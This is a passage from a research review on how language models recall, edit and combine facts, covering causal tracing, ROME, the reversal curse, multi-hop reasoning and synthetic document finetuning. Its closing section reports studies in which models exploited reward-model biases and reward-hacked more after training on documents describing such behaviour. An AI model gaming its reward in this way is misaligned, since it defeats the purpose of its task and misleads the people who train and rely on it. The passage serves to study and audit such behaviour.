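To study the first step, the researchers listed the 50 words to which the internal state at the subject's last token gave the highest scores. For Iron Man, these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the listed words occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off the early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

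For the other two steps, they stopped the last token from attending to certain earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, mainly in later layers. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the model's final answer was the highest-ranked word in what an attention layer added at the last token. In the representation at the subject, that answer had ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting the answer and not just passing on the most prominent word.

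The model first retrieves many facts about Beats Music and later selects the relevant one. The state at a token can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the model retrieves these facts before it has processed "is owned by". A lookup in a table with one entry for each pair of subject and relation would need both from the start.

Some of the selection still looks like a stored table. In about 30% of successful extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head directly linked the subject to its attribute. The most frequently used heads held hundreds of these subject-attribute pairs.

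Other models may recall facts differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers are key to recall in GPT-type models, but reports that recall in Qwen-type models depends more on attention. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that reading words off a middle layer is only approximate.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

A year earlier, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had looked for the internal states that matter most to a factual answer. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

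1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers record its internal states.
2. They add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so that the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one internal state from the first run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single internal state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Most of this effect ran through the feed-forward layers.

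If a feed-forward layer stores facts, researchers should be able to change a fact by rewriting one entry. Meng and colleagues treated the layer's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that turns a key k for the subject into a value v, so that Wk ≈ v. To give the key k* a new value v*, their method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

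The matrix C records how keys vary in ordinary text, which helps limit the damage to other facts. In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and drops out. Suppose k* is (1, 0), its old value is (3, 1) and its new value is (0, 2). The edit then adds (−3, 1) to the layer's output for k*. For the key (0, 1), which is orthogonal to k*, the output stays the same. For the key (0.5, 1), the output changes by half as much, (−1.5, 0.5). So an edit can also affect similar subjects, as one would expect in a fuzzy lookup.

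To measure this, the researchers inserted thousands of false facts into GPT-2, one at a time, and also asked the model about similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

| Method | New answer preferred, original wording | New answer preferred, reworded prompt | Right answer preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Finetuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
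| Finetuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing a fact with ROME changed more than one reply. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. The inserted fact mentioned neither Lister nor vaccines, so other parts of the model had used it and produced false details.

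However, each edit worked in only one direction. According to Meng and colleagues, the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. A table with subjects as its keys would have the same limitation.

### Whether editing confirms the location

The success of these edits seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores its facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact.

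Stronger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little when the researchers used other editing methods and other measures of success, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. The match was closest when they edited the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, as in causal tracing itself, but even then tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

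Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up across many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others have contributed. Similarly, a library could change the fines its readers pay by altering the rate in its rulebook, the formula in its software or the total on the printed bill, so changing a fine by editing the bill would not show that the rate is stored there. ROME shows that a feed-forward layer can hold a fact in a form the rest of the model can use, but not that the original fact was stored in that layer.

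### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lookup is most plausible when a model recalls a single fact. It is harder to explain how a model answers a two-hop question that way, because the answer requires combining two separately stored facts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

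The researchers built a more readable version of the model by replacing its feed-forward units with 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They then drew an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the arrows show how strongly one feature affects another. They grouped related features by hand. The simplified graph for Dallas contains these paths:

- "Dallas" activates "Texas".
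- "Capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital.
- These features and "Texas" together make "Austin" more likely.
- "Dallas" also makes "Austin" more likely directly, without going through "Texas".

The last path is a shortcut, which is what a memorised association between Dallas and Austin would look like. The model therefore seems to use a two-step route and a stored association at the same time.

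Because the graph describes the readable version, the researchers tested the graph's main predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most informative test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only stored "Austin" as the answer to the whole question, we would not expect this change to produce the capital of California. Swapping in features for places that are not US states also worked, but some of these swaps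 needed a stronger intervention.

Each of the two steps could still be a lookup, first from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. But by chaining lookups, a model can answer questions it has no stored entry for. Suppose a model stores the state of each of 1,000 cities, and ten facts about each of 50 states. These 1,500 entries can answer 10,000 questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" If the model then learns which state one more city is in, it can answer ten more questions.

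It is unclear how often models work this way. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only successful cases. Even in those cases, the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. The method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain how attention heads select tokens, which is central to the three-step account of recall.

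### Swapping the intermediate step in newer models

In 2026, Anthropic applied similar swaps to larger sets of prompts in its Claude 4.5 models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method called the Jacobian lens, which starts from the matrix

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Here h is the internal state in a middle layer, and h_final is the state in the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The average is over many tokens in 1,000 prompts. J estimates how a small change in the middle layer usually affects what the model writes. For each word in the vocabulary, J gives a direction in the internal state, and pushing the state in that direction generally makes the model more likely to use the word at some point.

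One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-hop prompts, swaps like this produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

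The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8". If it did, swapping the intermediate concept would simply replace one answer with another. The concept swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than the answer swap, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal before it retrieves the number of legs.

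The same swap could also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a table with a separate entry for each question, each entry would have to be changed separately. Across 16 types of question, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

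The many failures could mean that the model sometimes uses a shortcut, as in the Dallas example, but they could also come from the method. The lens covers only concepts with single-token names, and the swaps failed mostly where the lens had detected little of the original concept.

Other tasks did not depend on these representations. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers call tasks like continuing the passage automatic, and they include one-step factual recall among them. This fits the view that recalling a single fact is closer to lookup, while combining facts requires an intermediate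 result that different parts of the model can use.

Some calculations involve more than one intermediate result. When Opus 4.5 completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens output showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. Activation patching confirmed that those layers mattered to the calculation in that order.

### Answering from the prompt and answering from memory

In all these examples, the model had to supply a fact from its weights. If the prompt contains the fact, the model can copy it instead. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two cases in Vicuna-7B, Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B.

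The researchers wrote a short passage for each of a set of factual questions, then altered it in one of two ways. In the first version, the passage gave a plausible wrong answer, for example that the Space Needle is in New York, and the model answered "New York" from the passage. In the second, a dash replaced the answer, and the model answered "Seattle" from memory. The researchers then replaced the outputs of individual attention heads and feed-forward layers with outputs from a run on an unrelated passage and question, looking for a small set of parts whose replacement would almost eliminate the answer.

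About ten attention heads were enough for answers from the passage, though in Llama-3-8B a single feed-forward layer was also important. Answers from memory required more than 30 heads, and the feed-forward layers mattered more. The two sets of parts had little overlap.

Some of the difference may come from the prompts, because a passage with a dash in place of the answer is odd text. But the result agrees with other evidence that feed-forward layers help recall stored facts and that attention heads, such as induction heads, can copy from the prompt.

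It also means that success with information in the prompt is weak evidence that a model can use the same information from training. GPT-3, for example, did better with the fictitious chatbots when the information was in the prompt. But Basu and colleagues studied facts, and a rule about behaviour may take a different route through the model.

### How a new fact reaches existing circuits

A model that trains on a new fact has to store it, and also needs a way to retrieve it and apply it to other questions. Feng and colleagues call the parts of a model that do this "extractive structures". The Pierre Curie edit suggests that such parts can exist before the model learns the fact. ROME changed one matrix, and the rest of the model, which had never trained on the new fact, used it to write about Curie's colleagues and discoveries.

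If so, a new fact should be most useful when training stores it in a form that these parts can already read. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves a related result for a very simple model. After such a model has stored many facts in pretraining, finetuning it on questions about some of them can make the others available too, but the finetuning has to cover enough of the ways the pretraining text expressed the facts.

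*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) examines which of a model's existing facts support new inferences. In one example, a model learns to associate Paris with "crab" and is then tested on whether it also gives "crab" for Munich. To do so, it must use something it has already stored about the two cities. The paper calls a fact "active" if it supports such inferences and "inert" if the model can only recall it.

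If the model were only a lookup table, none of its facts would be active. The researchers could better predict which facts were active from how easily a linear formula could read them off the model's internal state before finetuning than from how well the model could recall them. This measure still predicted generalisation after they controlled for recall, the size of the relation and how often the subject appeared.

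## Facts that models memorise but fail to use

A finetuned model can often repeat a new fact but fail on a question whose answer follows directly from it. A lookup table would fail in the same way, because it returns an entry only when given that entry's key. These failures are the best evidence that models store some of what they learn in something like a table.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" cannot answer questions such as "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" They finetuned GPT-3-175B on facts about 30 invented people whose names always came before their descriptions, and 30 others whose names always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

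| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50% is partly due to the scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.)

A model with zero accuracy could still give the right name a slightly higher probability, so the researchers also compared probabilities. In 12 finetuning runs with four sizes of GPT-3, the right name was no more probable than a random one. More data, other models and other training settings did not help, nor did adding facts about other people in both orders. But when the sentence was in the prompt, even a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights could reverse it almost every time.

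The training objective explains part of this. On the text "A is B", training raises

log p(A) + log p(B | "A is").

Neither term contains the probability of A after "B is", so training does not raise that probability directly. A good learner could still raise it indirectly, because pretraining text often states a fact in both orders. Berglund and colleagues therefore call the curse a failure of meta-learning. They suggest that training adds information about B to the model's internal state at A but leaves the state at B unchanged. ROME's edits, which also work in only one direction, fit this explanation.

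The reversal curse affects instructions too. The researchers finetuned Llama models on 1,100 instructions, written either as "Answer [question] with [answer]" or as "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". The training text also showed 1,000 of them being followed. On the other 100, the models gave the right answer over 80% of the time when the instruction put the question first, but less than 7% of the time when it put the answer first. The two forms mean the same thing, so a model that had learned the instruction as a rule would follow both. When the question comes first, the answer already follows it in the training text, much as in a demonstration, so the models may have reached even 80% with little use of the instruction's meaning.

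Evidence from facts about real people is weaker. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 celebrity-parent pairs. Given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity in only 33% of those pairs. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text named the parent first or the celebrity first, and its developers may have trained it not to discuss private individuals. However, Llama models without such training showed a similar gap.

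### Objections and remedies

Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, object that a model should not always reverse a sentence with "is", because the word has more than one meaning. For example, all students are humans, but not all humans are students. This objection is weak here because each description in the experiment fits only one person, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) notes. Their better objection is that the original test asked models to produce the name, and a model might accept "B is A" as true without being likely to write it.

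Shaki and colleagues therefore asked yes-or-no questions about relations such as "smaller than". They added new tokens to Llama-3-8B and trained only the numbers that represent them. When trained on the minimum set of facts needed to work out the answers, the model averaged 45%, no better than guessing. The average rose to 65% when the training data also illustrated other properties of the relation. The model was also more accurate on pairs of tokens further apart in the order, even though chaining stored comparisons would take more steps for those pairs. Training had apparently placed the tokens along a scale rather than storing each comparison separately.

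The reversal curse is less severe with other training objectives. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in text, compared with 0% for Llama. A new finetuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen strings such as names intact, which also helped a great deal. They think the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens of ordinary text because most facts are rare and may never appear in the opposite order.

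So the curse is not a limit on what a network can store. These remedies train the model to predict A from B as well as B from A, which is like adding a second key to a table, so they are not evidence that a model can infer one direction from the other.

### The same documents in training and in the prompt

The original comparison with prompting was uneven, because the prompt contained only the relevant sentence and a few others. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They compared finetuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting all or a large part of the set into the prompt.

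The model with the documents in its prompt answered the reversed questions about invented celebrities almost perfectly. The finetuned model scored close to zero, although random guessing among the four names would have given 25%. It tended to choose names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whatever the description.

The gap was smaller on other tests. In one, the model had to draw conclusions from pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The finetuned model scored somewhat above chance, but the model did much better with the statements in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the finetuned model relied on association, because seeing X with Y and Y with Z makes "All X include Z" a likely sentence. Association gives valid conclusions for some forms of argument, but not for most.

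The largest test used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. The articles kept real-world structure but used nonsense words for the nouns, verbs and adjectives, so "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". The finetuned model did better than chance even on reversed facts, probably because related facts gave it another way to infer the answer. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the wings may help it conclude that an eagle is a bird. Prompting still gave better results than finetuning overall, but neither method did well on categories for which the articles gave only one fact.

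To improve finetuning, Lampinen and colleagues put the documents into a model's prompt, had it write out what followed from them, and added these inferences to the training data. The finetuned model improved on most of the tests and often beat the model that had the documents in its prompt. However, one of the instructions for writing the inferences included examples of reversed sentences, so the new training data probably stated many of the tested conclusions outright. The model had already made the inferences while the facts were in its prompt, so training only had to store them.

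A smaller experiment used an invented mathematical procedure instead of facts. One rule turned bˣ into xᵇ, and others combined the results. With few examples, putting them in the prompt again worked better than finetuning on them. But models did about as well on new combinations of operations as on new examples of the combinations in the training data, as one would expect if they had learned the operations separately, though the scoring gave credit for partly correct answers.

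The advantage of putting information in the prompt also has limits. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse on some tests when it worked from the prompt than after finetuning. The larger model, with the documents in its prompt, became much less accurate when the celebrities' names were replaced with nonsense. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often guess at random when a prompt adds distracting premises to the two they need.

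Finetuning did work better than prompting when GPT-3.5 had to identify hidden cities, but in that task every document about a city pushed the model towards the same answer. Here, each fact appears in only a few documents, and the test requires the model to use it in a way that training did not reward.

### Combining two separately learned facts

Two-hop questions, like the harder chatbot test, require two stored facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) finetuned four models on facts about invented couples, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born and required the models to answer without writing out any steps. The training data gave 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 of the 693 couples, it also included the two-hop question with its answer, so that the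 models could learn to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243 couples.

All four models, including GPT-4o, learned the separate facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. Without the steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two models whose output probabilities the researchers could measure, the right city was hardly more probable than a random one from the test set.

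The order of the layers does not seem to fully explain the failure. A model has to find "Hay" before it can look up where Hay was born, so the first fact has to be in an earlier layer than the second. But if facts ended up in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50%. When Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second into layers 12 to 24, the model still failed. Training a middle layer to represent the spouse's name did not help either, because the model learned to do this only for the couples whose two-hop questions it had trained on.

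Models sometimes succeeded when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. Success after training on a shared document is weaker evidence of reasoning, because the model can learn to associate Russ with Showing directly.

The more informative success came from combining a new fact with an old one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts, such as a person's favourite programming language, then asked who created that language. The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so it should have answered about 64% of the two-hop questions correctly if it could always combine the two facts. It answered about 20% correctly. No document had linked these people to the answers, so the model must have combined the facts internally to get those right.

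Balesni and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from the form of the intermediate result. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns whom Russ married, but to use "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The output form may not work for looking up the second fact. Real programming languages appear in both roles throughout pretraining, which may be why the second experiment worked better, although the researchers do not explain the difference.

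### More hops in newer models

To rule out memorised answers in tests with real facts, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) excludes questions whose first and last items may have appeared together in training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) instead uses numbers to link unrelated facts, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Few documents would connect such facts, and always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%.

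| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without the added numbers, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but each extra token gives the model another position at which to compute. Meaningless text would not help a lookup table that matches whole prompts, so this is further evidence that the models were computing an answer. There is a small chance the Gemini figures are too high, because users cannot switch off the model's written reasoning and Greenblatt had to use a workaround.

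Doing the steps in sequence is harder than recalling several facts at once. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly added the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts. Retrieving the facts from memory also adds difficulty. When the prompt repeated the question and included a table of the possible facts for each hop, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

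Models have kept getting better at answering without written steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate on it falls to 50%. That length has doubled about once a year since 2019, reaching roughly three minutes with GPT-5.5.

GPT-6 Astra then brought a larger improvement on multi-hop questions. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts. Four of them asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the person a city's airport is named after, and each prompt described the city less directly than the last.

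| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy fell as the description of the city grew longer. It should have stayed the same if Astra had been skipping the geography and guessing a well-known airport with an inventor's name. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops and Sol's at two to three, but stresses that the test was informal.

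Subramani suspects that Astra's design helps. Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through some of its layers more than once. It can therefore use a result from a late layer to look up a fact stored in an earlier one. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general ability instead. Recent models can chain facts they learned in pretraining, so the failures with invented couples do not apply to everything a model knows.

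### Recalling a fact and using it

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, examined the internals of finetuned models to find where the second step fails. They trained Qwen and Llama models on facts from biomedical and academic databases, most of which the models had not known. For example, they trained the models to answer which gene or protein is expressed in embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). They then tested whether the models could name the drug when given only "embryo", a question that was not in the training data.

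After training on 1,000 biomedical facts, Qwen-2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of them but answered only 12.4% of the questions that required chaining facts together. Dai and colleagues call this the "Knowing-Using Gap". But the model answered 77.4% of the questions that asked which item two facts had in common. Those are easier for a lookup table because the shared item is usually the stored answer for each fact.

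Larger models had the gap too, and adding more facts did not close it. When the researchers used LoRA to train on the facts for one question at a time, the models answered about a third of the chaining questions. In the runs that succeeded, the model usually began to answer correctly about five or six passes through the data after it had memorised the facts, a delay that resembles grokking. The researchers think most runs failed because a model that already predicts the training answers has almost no loss left to cause further changes.

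### Moving an internal state to another layer

To test whether the missing information was already in the model, Dai and colleagues used a form of activation patching that they call self-patching:

1. Give the finetuned model a chaining question and record the internal state at the first entity, here "embryo", after every layer.
2. Run the same question again, but at one layer replace the state at "embryo" with the state recorded at another.
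3. Let the remaining layers finish the computation and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The copied state comes from the same model and the same question, so the procedure adds no outside information. Copying a late state into a middle layer lets the middle layers process it again, much like the loop in a looped transformer.

| Chaining accuracy | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
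|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 7.8% | 11.4% | 12.4% |
| With written steps | 13.2% | 28.8% | 39.0% |
| State copied from an unrelated question | 15.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% |
| Own state, best pair of layers | 44.0% | 54.2% | 50.4% |

The last row is an upper bound, because it counts a question as solved if any pair of layers gives the right answer. Someone who did not already know the answer could not choose the pair this way. Trying many pairs also makes it more likely that at least one is right by chance. A model with 28 layers has 784 pairs, and if each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the right answer by chance, at least one would do so for 54% of questions. Real attempts are far from independent, so the true effect of luck must be smaller, but the example shows why a control is necessary.

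The control with unrelated states is not quite an equal comparison, because it copied each state only into the same layer and so allowed far fewer attempts. Other results are better evidence that the successes were not due to luck. Successful copies mostly went from early or late layers into middle ones, instead of being scattered. Taking the state from the original training question produced a very similar pattern. On questions that Qwen-2.5-7B had failed, copying the state at the entity worked 64% of the time, compared with 14% at a random token.

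Dai and colleagues conclude that the model stores the new facts in layers where the middle layers, which combine facts, cannot use them. This would explain how a model can recall facts perfectly but fail to reason with them. But Qwen-2.5-7B reached only 39% even when it wrote out the steps, so where the facts are stored cannot be the whole problem. Another cause may be that the training data gave each fact only as a single question. A lack of rewordings also made it hard for GPT-3 to use descriptions of chatbots.

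### Training the layers to match

If the problem is where the model stores a fact, training could move it. Dai and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls the state in a middle layer towards the state in a later one:

loss = −log p(answer | question) + λ · |h_mid − h_late|² / |h_late|².

Here h_mid and h_late are the states at the entity's tokens, halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers. The method holds h_late fixed and moves only h_mid towards it. The training data still contained only single facts, and nobody patched the models during the test.

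| Chaining accuracy | Plain finetuning | With the extra term (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

Recall stayed at about 98%. The gain was consistent across random starts, but the best result was far below the upper bound from self-patching. The same term had no effect when applied to the tokens just before the entity, so the location matters.

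The direction of the pull seems to matter less. In pilot runs on Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised accuracy to 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 raised it to 15.9%. An intermediate result may need the same form when it is an output as when it is used as a key. The pilot results fit this explanation at least as well as they fit the idea that facts are stuck in late layers.

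### One mechanism for correct and false inferences

A model that does draw conclusions from new facts may draw the wrong ones. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the same mechanism produces both right and wrong conclusions. Suppose a model trains on the facts that Alice lives in Paris, Alice speaks French and Raul lives in Paris. It may then infer that Raul speaks French. If the second fact is instead that Alice codes in Java, the model may infer in the same way that Raul codes in Java.

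The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion weights on invented people in five groups. Everyone in a group shared the same two facts, but for 80% of the people, the training data gave only the first. The models then ranked ten possible answers for the missing fact, with 0 as the top rank. If a model ranked the five languages above the other answers but in random order, the correct language would have an average rank of 2.

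| Association | Range of average ranks across the five models |
|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 to 4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15 to 3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82 to 1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 to 1.28 |

Every model handled real associations easily, presumably because pretraining had already taught them. Some models also learned arbitrary associations well from only four complete examples per group, while others did little better than guessing. The arbitrary inferences are reasonable given the training data, though Huang and colleagues call them hallucinations. If everyone from Paris whose programming language is known uses Java, Java is a sensible guess for Raul. The mistake is to treat a coincidence in a small set of documents as a fact about the world.

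To explain the mechanism, the researchers analysed a transformer with one layer and a single attention head. With fixed attention, its score for an answer a, given a person s and a relation r, is

W(a, s) + W(a, r).

W can be a single weight matrix or, as in ordinary transformers, the product of two matrices. Both versions can represent the same functions, and both learned the training facts perfectly. But only the two-matrix version inferred the missing facts.

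A simplified example shows why. Write 1 for each known fact and x for the missing one:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

With a single matrix, training favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. That sum is 3 + x², so x becomes 0 and the model makes no prediction about Raul's language. With two matrices, training favours the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and tends to be low when rows or columns repeat a pattern. For x up to 1, the norm is √(4 + (x − 1)²), which is smallest when x is 1. Raul's row then matches Alice's, and the model infers that he speaks French.

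So one model can become a lookup table while another, with the same data and the same possible functions, fills gaps in the table. Fuzzy lookup could still explain this, since a system that treats people from the same city as similar would copy Alice's language to Raul. Filling gaps also requires at least one person in each group with both facts, so it does not explain how a model could act on a rule that its training text states without examples. Huang and colleagues prove that one such person is enough for the simple model to favour the right answer, and the proof applies equally to French and Java.

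## Rules that are described in training but never demonstrated

A held-out rule is described in a model's training data but never demonstrated in its finetuning. The experiments with fictitious chatbots suggest that models can sometimes act on a description alone, but the models were already familiar with all of the tasks from pretraining. Later experiments use invented rules and teach them with far more text, often tens of millions of tokens instead of a few hundred sentences.

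### From a short specification to thousands of documents

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on many machine-written documents that present a chosen fact or rule as part of the world. The version in *Believe It or Not* starts from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. It then has four steps:

1. A language model lists types of document that could mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks.
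2. It proposes specific documents of each type.
3. It writes each document, then criticises and revises it.
4. The researchers add an equal number of ordinary web pages and finetune another model to predict all of this text.

A typical run uses 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) varies its documents by pairing a list of AI behaviours with a list of document types, so one document might be a podcast transcript about AIs that seek power by deception. A few hundred behaviours and a hundred types are enough for thousands of documents with little repetition.

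Variety seems to matter more for using a fact than for recalling it. *Believe It or Not* kept the number of documents fixed and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. This made little difference on direct questions about the fact, but a large difference when the fact was only indirectly relevant. For example, a model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F, 100 degrees hotter than usual, might be asked to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Rewording the chatbot descriptions had helped GPT-3 act on them, and here varied documents worked better than rewordings.

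A model that trains only on documents about one subject starts to bring it up where it isn't relevant. After training on documents about a drug for the nerve disease ALS, for instance, a model might mention the drug when someone asks about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages makes this less common.

### Descriptions that changed behaviour

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during reinforcement learning. A reward model is biased when it gives higher scores for features that don't make a response better. The researchers trained a language model on synthetic documents about many such biases, but had it practise exploiting only some of them. The model then also exploited others that it had encountered only in the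 documents.

A lookup table of the practised cases would have no entries for the other biases, so the model must have learned something from the documents. But the practice probably helped too, because it could have taught the model to exploit any bias it had learned about. Demonstrations for extra chatbots may have helped GPT-3 in the same way.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that described reward hacking but did not demonstrate it. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by defeating its purpose, for example by exaggerating a phone's merits in a review. One set of documents described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and another described it as never doing it. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell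 to 3.5% after training on the second.

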